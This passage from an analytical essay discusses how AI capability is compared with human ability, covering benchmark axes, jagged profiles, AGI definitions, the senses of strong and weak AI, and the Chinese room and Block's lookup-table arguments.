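| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and chemistry and biology questions from WMDP | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, as in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
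| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Below people, but no recent leading model has taken the defining tests |

AI models have a large lead over human experts on science tests. The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts, and 81% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 43% for experts. The lab found that every model since 2023 was above the human tiers on this axis, but it concludes that scores on these tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do science. The chemistry test covers the whole field, and someone with a chemistry PhD knows only one part of it very well.

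The four axes also predict scores much better. The lab estimated how much probability each version would give to scores that were not used to fit it. The total log probability was about 1,000 units higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33. Four axes without the lab's extra assumptions about people and model families gained almost 900, so most of the improvement comes from the axes themselves. Part of the improvement must come from the benchmarks that people find easy, since the single axis had to fit them too in this comparison. Some also comes from the models, which supply most of the scores and differ from each other in more than one way.

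### What the human scores leave open

The lab had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker. Many sets of abilities and weights fit those scores equally well, so the lab added two assumptions. The first is that some human tiers are at least as good as others on every ability, so that experts never fall below skilled generalists. The second is that new models in a family improve on older ones, though this assumption can be overridden by the data. Without both assumptions, repeated calculations produced two different sets of axes.

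The finding that models still trail experts in fluid intelligence depends heavily on the first assumption. The lab's list of human scores has no expert results for ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. Skilled generalists scored 98% on ARC-AGI, so the assumption puts experts at 98% or higher. That may well be true, but a chemist isn't obviously better at visual puzzles than an engineer or a carpenter.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs settled on a different solution. Their axes matched those of the other six, but the human tiers were on average 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. In those four runs, the best models are about to pass every human tier at long tasks but are still below average people at puzzles. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The lab's forecast that models will reach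 expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 comes from the other six runs. The lab did this work before Astra's release, so its placement of the best models may already be out of date.

Some of the human scores are also weak evidence. The skilled generalists' score on hard competition maths comes from one computer science student who doesn't especially like maths. Testing a second student would probably have taken less work than adding a fourth axis, and the lab most wants more reliable human scores.

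### Jagged profiles

An AI system has a *jagged profile* if it is above human level on some tasks and below it on others that humans find easier. For example, VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers as saying that models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time.

The pattern is older than language models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation compared with perception. Machines could therefore be superhuman at some intellectual tasks but perform poorly at others that seem basic. If he was right, a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

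The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the experiment involved 758 consultants, and a language model greatly improved their work on tasks within its abilities. On another task, about as hard but beyond the model's abilities, consultants did worse with its help than without it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier".

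The experiment tested people working with a model, not the model alone. If the consultants had known where the frontier was, they could have ignored the model on the harder task and done no worse than without it. Their lower scores suggest that they trusted it when they shouldn't have. The experiment also used a model from 2023, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* advises repeating such tests on each new model, since a new model can often do tasks that the previous one couldn't.

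The mathematician Terence Tao criticized a popular drawing that shows human ability as a round disk and AI ability as a spiky shape around it. He called the disk misleading because human performance is also very spiky, and he thinks cognitive tasks vary in far too many ways for any two-dimensional picture to be accurate.

Morris and colleagues deal with this by using the human pattern of abilities as the baseline. A model that is good and bad at the same things as people counts as smooth, however uneven people's abilities are. Jaggedness in this sense measures how far a system's profile differs from ours, so it is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strangeness. If octopuses were the baseline instead, humans would count as jagged.

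### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned such a profile into a definition. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth ten points:

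| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on every measure here, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. The comparison with people is less informative. The maximum of ten points means a system does everything the tests ask of an educated adult. A model that does mathematics far better than any adult still gets ten, so the total can show how close a system has come to the human standard but not how far it has passed it.

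The choice of abilities also affects the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard list in this tradition has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and the sense of movement. Leaving these out of a test of the mind is reasonable, but it also removes tasks like threading a needle, which people still do better.

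GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories because it cannot keep learning from experience after training. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, which is expensive and fails on tasks that take weeks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". A defender of the performance criterion could answer that people also make up for limited memory by keeping diaries. Whether the workaround should count depends on whether we are comparing a model with an unaided person or a whole system with a person and their tools.

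Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total score may be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build that concern into the score. He averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. But the result depends on how he treats zeros. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, it would have been about 39%. Nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to justify choosing one replacement over the other.

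### Whether profiles are becoming more even

If AI abilities were converging on the human pattern, a single axis would become a better approximation. Morris and colleagues propose a *jaggedness index* to track any such convergence. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, and cap the result at 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these numbers across tasks. A model gets 0 if it is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it.

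They illustrated the index with competition maths and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the human average in maths and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above in maths and 0.47 above on the puzzles, which gives 0.91. This fall may overstate the move towards evenness, because the maths test has only 15 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.2, which left little room for improvement. A model with full marks on both tests would get about 0.47 even if its maths was vastly better than its vision.

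Whether GPT-5's scores across the ten abilities are more even than GPT-4's depends on the measure. The standard deviation rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so the scores became slightly more uneven in absolute terms. But the average more than doubled, so the scores became much more even relative to the average. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models.

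Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) found uneven growth in a larger study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first gave parts of a standard adult IQ test to six models of the GPT-4 generation. The models generally scored above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th percentile and the others scored below the 1st.

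They then wrote a harder test with 428 questions and gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold across these models, but some parts of the test improved much more than others. Two parts required the same algebra, working out the weights of shapes from balanced scales, but one described the scales in words and the other showed them in pictures. The models nearly mastered the version in words, while their scores on the picture version rose much more slowly. They improved least at noticing what was missing from an image.

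This is good evidence that one ability can lag behind another even when the underlying problem is the same. It doesn't show whether the gap between models and people is becoming more even, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues scaled the second test to models' performance, not people's.

Particular weaknesses can also disappear quickly. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro producing 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 got it right, and that o3 also did much better than earlier models on the failures listed in another post, published a day before o3's release. These cases don't show that new weaknesses are becoming harder to find, as we would expect if ability profiles were becoming even.

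### The ladder of species

Comparative psychologists once ranked living species on the old ladder that Kelly mentions. In 1969, Hodos and Campbell criticised this practice because evolution is a branching tree. Monkeys did not evolve from rats, so the difference between them does not represent a stage in human evolution.

Researchers have found general factors in dogs and orangutans, but these describe differences within each species, so they aren't enough to rank species on a single scale or to show whether dogs rank above orangutans. Comparing species requires treating each one as a single test-taker. Some researchers have done this with primates and found a general factor there too, which supports a rough ranking of fairly close relatives.

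It is much less clear that such a ranking extends to distantly related species. Another commenter on the post about intelligence graphs had read that bees can count to four or five, which is more than some mammals and very young children can, and asked where bees should go on the curve. Language models are like the primates in this comparison because they have similar designs and learn from similar data, while people are more like the bees.

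### If the lowest abilities pass as well

A defender of the linear model can reply that unevenness matters less once even a system's weakest abilities are above human level, because the system then outperforms people on every task in question. Morris and colleagues similarly treat AGI as a rising floor of ability with spikes above it. They expect the unevenness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

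We can't tell from the jaggedness index whether a system has surpassed people at every task, because the index measures only the spread of its scores. For that, we need to follow its lowest score. A system that is 0.5 standard deviations above people on one task and 3 above on another beats them on both and has an index of 1.25, while one that is 0.5 below people on both tasks has an index of 0.

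Suppose we call an AI system human-level only if it is at least as good as the median adult at all ten abilities. If people's abilities follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, only one adult in eleven would pass, so this standard is stricter than "human-level" suggests. It would be fairer to compare the system's weakest ability with each person's weakest ability. We can do that only if the same people take all the tests, and the published human scores mostly come from different people on each test.

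To collect better data, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing cognition into ten faculties and measuring each with tasks kept out of the models' training. This would give a profile instead of a single score. If evaluators also gave the tasks to a representative group of people, and the tasks were hard enough that neither people nor models reached the maximum score, evaluators could check whether models' weakest faculty was improving relative to people's with each new model.

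The most convincing evidence would come from tests that don't exist yet. The lowest score on a fixed list of tests can rise simply because developers work on those tests. But test designers keep looking for tasks that people find easy and models fail. ARC-AGI-3 was an example until Astra. If designers searched hard for several years and found no more such tasks, the reply would be very plausible. People would then rank below those systems however the tasks were weighted, though two of the systems could still be impossible to rank against each other, like A and B.

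## Three meanings of strong and weak AI

"Strong AI" has three meanings. In Searle's sense, it is the claim that the right program would be a mind. In the capability sense, it is a system that can do most of what people can do. In a third sense, it is a system that understands the problems it solves. If AI systems outperformed people on every test that designers could think of, some would say that strong AI had arrived, and others would reply that no test can establish that. Both could be right, because they could be using different meanings.

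### Searle's two theses

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" and "strong AI" as names for two views. *Weak AI* is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by letting psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely. *Strong AI* is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them.

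Searle's example was a program by the AI researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, though the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give such answers because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claim that the program understands the story and shows how people understand it. Supporters of weak AI can use the program to test a theory about how people fill in gaps, without believing that it understands anything.

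These two supporters can agree about everything the program does now and its successors will do. Searle rejected strong AI without setting any limit on performance. In his best-known argument, the Chinese room, he assumes that a program's answers are as good as a native speaker's and still denies that running it produces understanding.

Searle also believed that machines can think, because he regarded people as machines. He thought that an artificial nervous system enough like ours would think too. If engineers built one and it understood English, it would be an artificial mind. Strong AI in his sense could still be false, because the understanding might come from the system's chemistry and not from a program.

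The meaning of weak AI soon changed. Smaill (2007) quotes a later book in which Searle describes it as the view that computers can simulate mental processes, much as they simulate the weather. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* instead describes it as the view that machines do or will act intelligently, while strong AI adds that these actions can be real intelligence. A chess engine fits the encyclopedia's version of weak AI much better than Searle's original one. It plays very well, but it does so by examining millions of positions, so a psychologist can learn little from it about how people play.

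### From a thesis to a kind of machine

In an essay for Forbes in August 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined "strong AI" as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" (quoted in Treder 2005, *Advanced Human Intelligence*). He contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, such as landing aeroplanes or diagnosing heart disease.

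According to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he also expected the hardware requirements to be within reach by 2020. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten quadrillion calculations per second, about 100 times what IBM's Blue Gene/L could do at the time. Such a forecast makes sense for a kind of machine but not for Searle's thesis, which is true or false regardless of how fast computers are.

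The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, stayed closer to Searle's meaning for longer. *Philosophy of AI* (Ljunglöf, 2013), a set of lecture slides on the book, describes weak AI as the belief that machines can act as if they are intelligent and strong AI as the belief that those machines are actually thinking. In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig still credit Searle with the distinction but note that "strong AI" has come to mean human-level or general AI.

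Ljunglöf adds that most AI researchers don't care whether machines really think. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared the question to whether submarines can swim. If researchers had little use for the philosophical sense of "strong AI", another sense may have replaced it more easily. Tyler, in *Against Strong AI*, suggests that outsiders overheard experts discussing the strong AI hypothesis and thought that "strong" described the machines. He gives no evidence for this, but the mistake is easy to make because "strong" can describe either a hypothesis that claims a lot or a machine that can do a lot. Tyler recommends avoiding the term altogether.

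Universities now teach both senses. Course notes from Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as a system that can do something at least as well as a human. By these definitions, every strong system is also weak, and a pocket calculator is weak AI because it does arithmetic at least as well as a human. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* asks students to distinguish narrow and general AI from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI.

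Even the capability sense combines how many tasks a system can attempt with how well it does them. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that language models are already general because they can attempt any task someone can describe to them. He thinks that everything since they appeared has been a change of degree, and that any performance threshold for AGI would be arbitrary.

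In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replied to an earlier version of this argument by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. They agree that generality is crucial, but they don't think it is enough if a model's code and mathematics are unreliable. If breadth were the only test, a model that attempted everything and did it all badly would count as strong. Agüera y Arcas is probably right that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but an arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as the voting age is.

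### Definitions that merge the meanings

Some definitions combine several of these meanings. IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021) treats strong AI as another name for AGI. It defines strong AI as being as intelligent and self-aware as a person and able to solve any kind of problem. IBM adds that strong AI develops a humanlike consciousness, whereas weak AI only simulates one.

A system could meet some of these requirements without the others. A program might do every office job without being aware of anything, and a mouse may be conscious even though it can't do any of those jobs. Solving an unlimited range of problems is well beyond human level, since no person can do it.

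IBM equates weak AI with narrow AI and says it can answer questions or play chess, but not both. Astra does both, so it isn't weak by this definition, but it isn't strong either unless it is self-aware. Neither category includes a system that is broad but not conscious, which is what many people think language models are.

Researchers merge the meanings too. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a way to measure ten cognitive faculties, quote a definition from the first book titled "Artificial General Intelligence". That definition requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" as well as the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones. Morris and colleagues discuss Searle's strong AI under a heading about conscious systems, though the passage they quote is about understanding and "other cognitive states".

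Searle later encouraged this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying in 2010 that he had shown that running a program is not enough for consciousness. The entry notes that his 1980 argument, which was about understanding, doesn't directly support that claim.

### Grasping a problem

In the third meaning, a system is weak on a problem if it solves the problem without grasping it, and strong if it solves and grasps it. If it can't solve the problem, it is neither.

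Suppose two pupils divide 1/2 by 1/4. Both turn the second fraction upside down, multiply, and get 2. One is only following a rule, while the other knows that the answer is 2 because two quarters fit into a half. The first pupil is weak on this problem and the second is strong, even though they wrote the same thing.

Unlike Searle's thesis, this definition applies to one problem at a time, so the first pupil could still be strong on addition. It also doesn't require consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, and that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. The source of the understanding doesn't matter either. An artificial brain that understood English because of its chemistry would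 be strong on English, although it would not support strong AI in Searle's sense.

We have to state the problem before we can call a system strong on it, because the label depends on how we describe the problem. A good player may fully understand why one move wins in a particular chess position, but perhaps nobody fully understands how to win at chess.

None of the definitions quoted above makes this distinction, but the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Judea Pearl each make a similar one.

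Deutsch's dividing line is *explanatory knowledge*, which means knowing why things are as they are. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. He wasn't surprised when the year 2000 came, and he expected 17,000 years to pass before a year began with 19 again, though nobody had ever observed such a gap. He could make these predictions because he knew how we number years, whereas someone who only extended the pattern would have expected another 19.

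Deutsch argues that an AGI must be able to create new explanations, which would make it different in kind from other programs, and that we can't define this ability by testing outputs. Unlike Searle, he thinks the right program would be enough, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. His distinction also differs from the third meaning, because he asks whether a system can create explanations at all. A program that could grasp fractions but never explain anything new would be strong on fractions under the third meaning, but it would not be an AGI for Deutsch.

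Pearl draws the line at having a causal model, which represents what causes what. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is about what to expect when we observe something, the middle about what will happen if we act, and the highest about what would have happened if we had acted differently. For example, suppose people who took aspirin today are more likely to have had a headache. We can use that pattern to guess who had a headache, but we need an experiment or some assumptions about causes to know whether aspirin causes headaches or cures them.

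In another 2018 paper, Pearl argued that systems that learn only statistical patterns can't be the basis for strong AI. He seems to have meant human-level intelligence, which is the capability sense of the term, and to have seen causal models as a way to reach it. His criterion is easier to test than Deutsch's, because we can ask a system questions from each rung of his ladder of causation. But the system may take a correct answer from a text by someone who already had a causal model, as Pearl acknowledged in 2023 when discussing language models.

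### The case for judging by performance

Alan Turing defended a version of the performance criterion in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with the game now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The 70% figure was a forecast, although IBM presents it as something Turing specified for the test.

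One objection was that a machine might write a sonnet without any thoughts or feelings behind it. Turing replied that we can't directly check whether other people think either, and that we politely assume they do. He pointed out that examiners question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learned it "parrot fashion". He did not dismiss understanding, but thought we detect it by asking good questions and should treat machines the same way. Searle called the test "unashamedly behavioristic" because giving the right answers is enough to pass it.

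Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks. They argue that what it can do is much easier to measure and matters more for judging its impact. One of their principles for defining AGI is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so an AGI need not understand as humans do or be conscious. They call Searle's strong AI impractical as a definition because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness. They don't adopt Turing's test either, because it often shows only how easily people are fooled and language models already pass some versions of it.

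They instead classify systems by performance and by generality:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator | Online crowd work by people |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
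| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess engine | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, though Morris and colleagues don't give an exact share. It must also be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed. The September 2025 revision still describes the language models of 2023, so it doesn't show where a current model belongs.

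Burnell and colleagues also set aside how a system works, but they would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice of comparison group can change the result considerably. A model might write better programs than 80% of those adults, most of whom can't program, and still be worse than the median programmer.

The calculator's place in the grid is odd. It beats everyone at arithmetic, so by performance alone it belongs at Level 5 with Stockfish. Morris and colleagues may be following the ordinary use of "AI". But any deeper reason to leave calculators out probably concerns how they work, which Morris and colleagues set aside on principle.

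Evaluators who use the performance criterion also care about how a system got its score, which is why Burnell and colleagues want tasks that models haven't seen in training. Memorised answers are a poor guide to performance on new questions, so they can justify this requirement without the idea of understanding.

The case for the performance criterion is strongest when we want to predict a system's effects. An employer deciding whether to use a model for bookkeeping mainly needs to know how often it makes mistakes, including on unusual accounts. But this doesn't show that a system that performs well understands what it is doing, and Morris and colleagues don't claim that it does. They allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make it possible to measure processes as well, so their principle is partly a judgement about what we can measure now.

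### Five systems compared

The table below applies all three meanings to five systems. One is an imaginary giant lookup table, which stores an expert reply to every possible conversation up to some length and only looks replies up. Searle's terms name theses rather than systems, so his column shows the answer to the question the theses are about.

| System | Does running a program give it a mind? (Searle's sense) | How much can it do? (capability sense) | Does it grasp the problems it solves? (third meaning) |
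|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No, on nearly every view | Weak: superhuman, but only at arithmetic | No, so it is weak |
| Chess engine | Contested | Weak: superhuman, but only at chess | Contested |
| Giant lookup table | Usually no, but contested | Strong at anything people can do by conversation | Usually no, but contested |
| 2026 language model | Contested | Contested: very broad, but uneven | Contested, and may vary by problem |
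| Child | The child has a mind, but whether a program produces it is contested | Broad, but below skilled adults at most tasks | Strong on sharing sweets equally, weak on times tables learned by rote |

Searle says that his adding machine understands nothing, but he quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. The chess engine is a more seriously disputed case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of strong AI hold that chess computers really do play intelligently. Someone might add that an engine that judges positions so well must grasp something about them.

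For the language model, even the capability column is contested, since OpenAI's president and ARC Prize disagree about whether Astra's launch brought AGI.

The seven-year-old is worse than the median skilled adult at nearly everything, so she would not reach Level 2 in the grid, but she understands many of the problems she can solve. The lookup table would match experts at anything they can do by conversation, and on most views it would understand none of it. Many people will find it absurd to call the table stronger. They may be relying on the understanding criterion, or they may be thinking of the child's ability to learn. The table can't learn anything beyond the conversations it stores, and Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new skills.

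## Performance without understanding

If a lookup table could match an expert in conversation and still understand nothing, good answers don't prove understanding. Odd mistakes, however, may be evidence that understanding is missing. A program that plays a game brilliantly and then makes a blunder no beginner would make may lack a concept that its good moves seemed to require.

### The Chinese room

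Searle imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other symbols, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands neither the questions nor his answers.

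The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short version of the argument. If we add two assumptions that the short version leaves unstated, it runs as follows:

1. If strong AI (in Searle's sense) is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run this program without understanding Chinese.
3. If Searle doesn't understand Chinese while he runs the program, nothing else in the room does either.
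4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
5. Therefore no computer understands Chinese just because it runs a program, and strong AI is false.

In 1984, Searle argued more generally that programs consist only of rules for handling symbols by their shape, that minds have thoughts with meanings, and that rules about shapes are not enough to produce meanings, so programs are not enough to produce minds. David Chalmers parodied this by arguing that recipes consist only of symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody works against anyone who confuses a written program with a running one, but it doesn't affect the Chinese room, because Searle is running the program there.

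### The systems, robot and other-minds replies

Supporters of the *systems reply* reject premise 3. They agree that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but they think the whole system does. That system includes the rulebook, the symbols and the scratch paper, and Searle is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do every step in his head. He would then be the whole system and could hold conversations in Chinese outside the room, but he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

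John McCarthy accepted this version of the example in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) and still favoured the systems reply. He pointed out that the man would be running an interpreter, as computers routinely do. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, and it can run a chess program without containing anything about chess. The philosopher David Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer wouldn't be Searle's height. The memories and opinions in the replies would come from the program. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, even if both depend on the same brain.

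Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is over whether good answers are enough. He also thinks the reply would attribute minds to too many things, since we could describe a stomach as processing information too. But the program, unlike a stomach, would also have answered a different question correctly.

Premise 3 depends on the principle that if Searle doesn't understand something, no part of him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a reason to doubt this. Parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them if asked. So the systems reply shows that premise 3 needs an argument, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

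The *robot reply* rejects premise 4. We know what hamburgers are partly because we have seen and eaten them. A computer in a robot body, with cameras and arms, could connect the word "hamburger" to the food in a similar way, which Searle can't do from inside the room.

Searle answers that the cameras would only supply more symbols. If some of the shapes he receives came from a camera and some of those he sends out moved the robot's arms, he would do the same work as before without knowing that either was happening. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind. Searle also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that understanding depends on the program's links with the world as well as on the program. This is a fair point against strong AI as he defined it, but it leaves open whether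 a robot could understand hamburgers.

The *other-minds reply* challenges the evidence for premise 3 by applying Turing's argument to the room. If we judge other people's understanding by what they say and do, we should judge the room by its answers.

Searle says the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He is right that evidence of understanding is different from understanding. But he also admits that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person until we found out it was running a program, so for him knowledge of the mechanism outweighs any behaviour. His critics ask what we should then say about aliens who spoke our language and whose biology we hadn't examined. The encyclopedia adds that if real understanding makes no difference to what anyone does, we can't test for it, and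 evolution couldn't have favoured it.

The example also relies on our intuitions about something extremely slow. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. At one operation per second, the same work would take Searle more than 6,000 years. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't prevent understanding. If he is right, the slow room might understand Chinese too, however implausible that seems.

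### Leaving consciousness out

Searle supports premise 2 by saying that it seems obvious to him that he understands nothing. This is good evidence if all understanding is conscious. But a system can grasp the problems it solves, and so be strong in the third sense, without being conscious. We therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on how things seem to Searle.

Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese that reads "The building is on fire." Following the rulebook, Searle writes "Thank you, I'm leaving now" in Chinese but stays in his chair. The note affects only the shapes he writes. This is a good reason to say that he doesn't understand it, whatever his experience is like, so premise 2 is still plausible.

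Premise 3 becomes harder to defend. If the program controls a robot, the robot may walk out, avoid the lift and warn the neighbours, while Searle, moving symbols inside it, doesn't know there is a fire. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, the robot is a reasonable candidate for understanding the note. Searle's ignorance isn't evidence against this, because he isn't the one responding to the fire.

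We say that toddlers and dogs understand some words without first settling what they experience. The encyclopedia also describes someone who answers "12" when asked for the sum of 5 and 7, but who consciously experiences hearing a question about 10 and 14. If this person answered every sum correctly and used the results sensibly, we would have little reason to deny that they understood addition.

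If consciousness is set aside, Searle's argument shows that following a program's instructions doesn't make a person understand what the program is about. It doesn't show that no program can grasp a problem. The argument also applies equally to every program, because Searle could follow any of them without understanding it. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but he insists that a computer's understanding "is zero". Yet a program that stores a thousand answers about restaurants seems different from one that works out the answers from what customers want and know. The third meaning of strong AI depends on this difference.

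### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He objected to one particular way of producing the responses. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

His machine works like this:

1. A team of programmers lists every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
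2. They keep only the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
4. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine would pass any one-hour conversation test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, whose sensible replies also come from somebody else.

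Block considers the objection that he is merely giving "intelligence" a new meaning. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds this out will stop treating the games as evidence of his ability. We therefore already accept that how someone produces a performance can affect what it shows.

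Another objection is that Block's standard would rule out every machine, since people program all of them. He answers that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, even if people built those in. He also doesn't require intelligent beings to think as we do, so he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently. He rules out only one kind of process, and he admits that he can't say exactly what richer kind intelligence requires.

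### How large the table would be

Suppose the interrogator types five sentences of ten words each, and on average only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. There are 10¹⁰ possible sentences per turn and 10⁵⁰ possible series of five. The machine needs a stored reply for each, so the table has about as many entries as the Earth has atoms. Ten turns would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These estimates are low, because a real interrogator could also type nonsense.

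McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a more realistic estimate of the table's size for a one-hour test. He allows the interrogator up to 85 words per turn, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones, and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists commonly discuss. A table covering fifty turns would need more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries.

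The programmers could try to shrink the table, for example by storing whatever name the interrogator gives instead of keeping a separate set of conversations for each name. McDermott argues that such tricks barely reduce the table's size. To shrink it enough, they would have to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic. That would amount to serious AI research, and the result would no longer be a simple lookup table.

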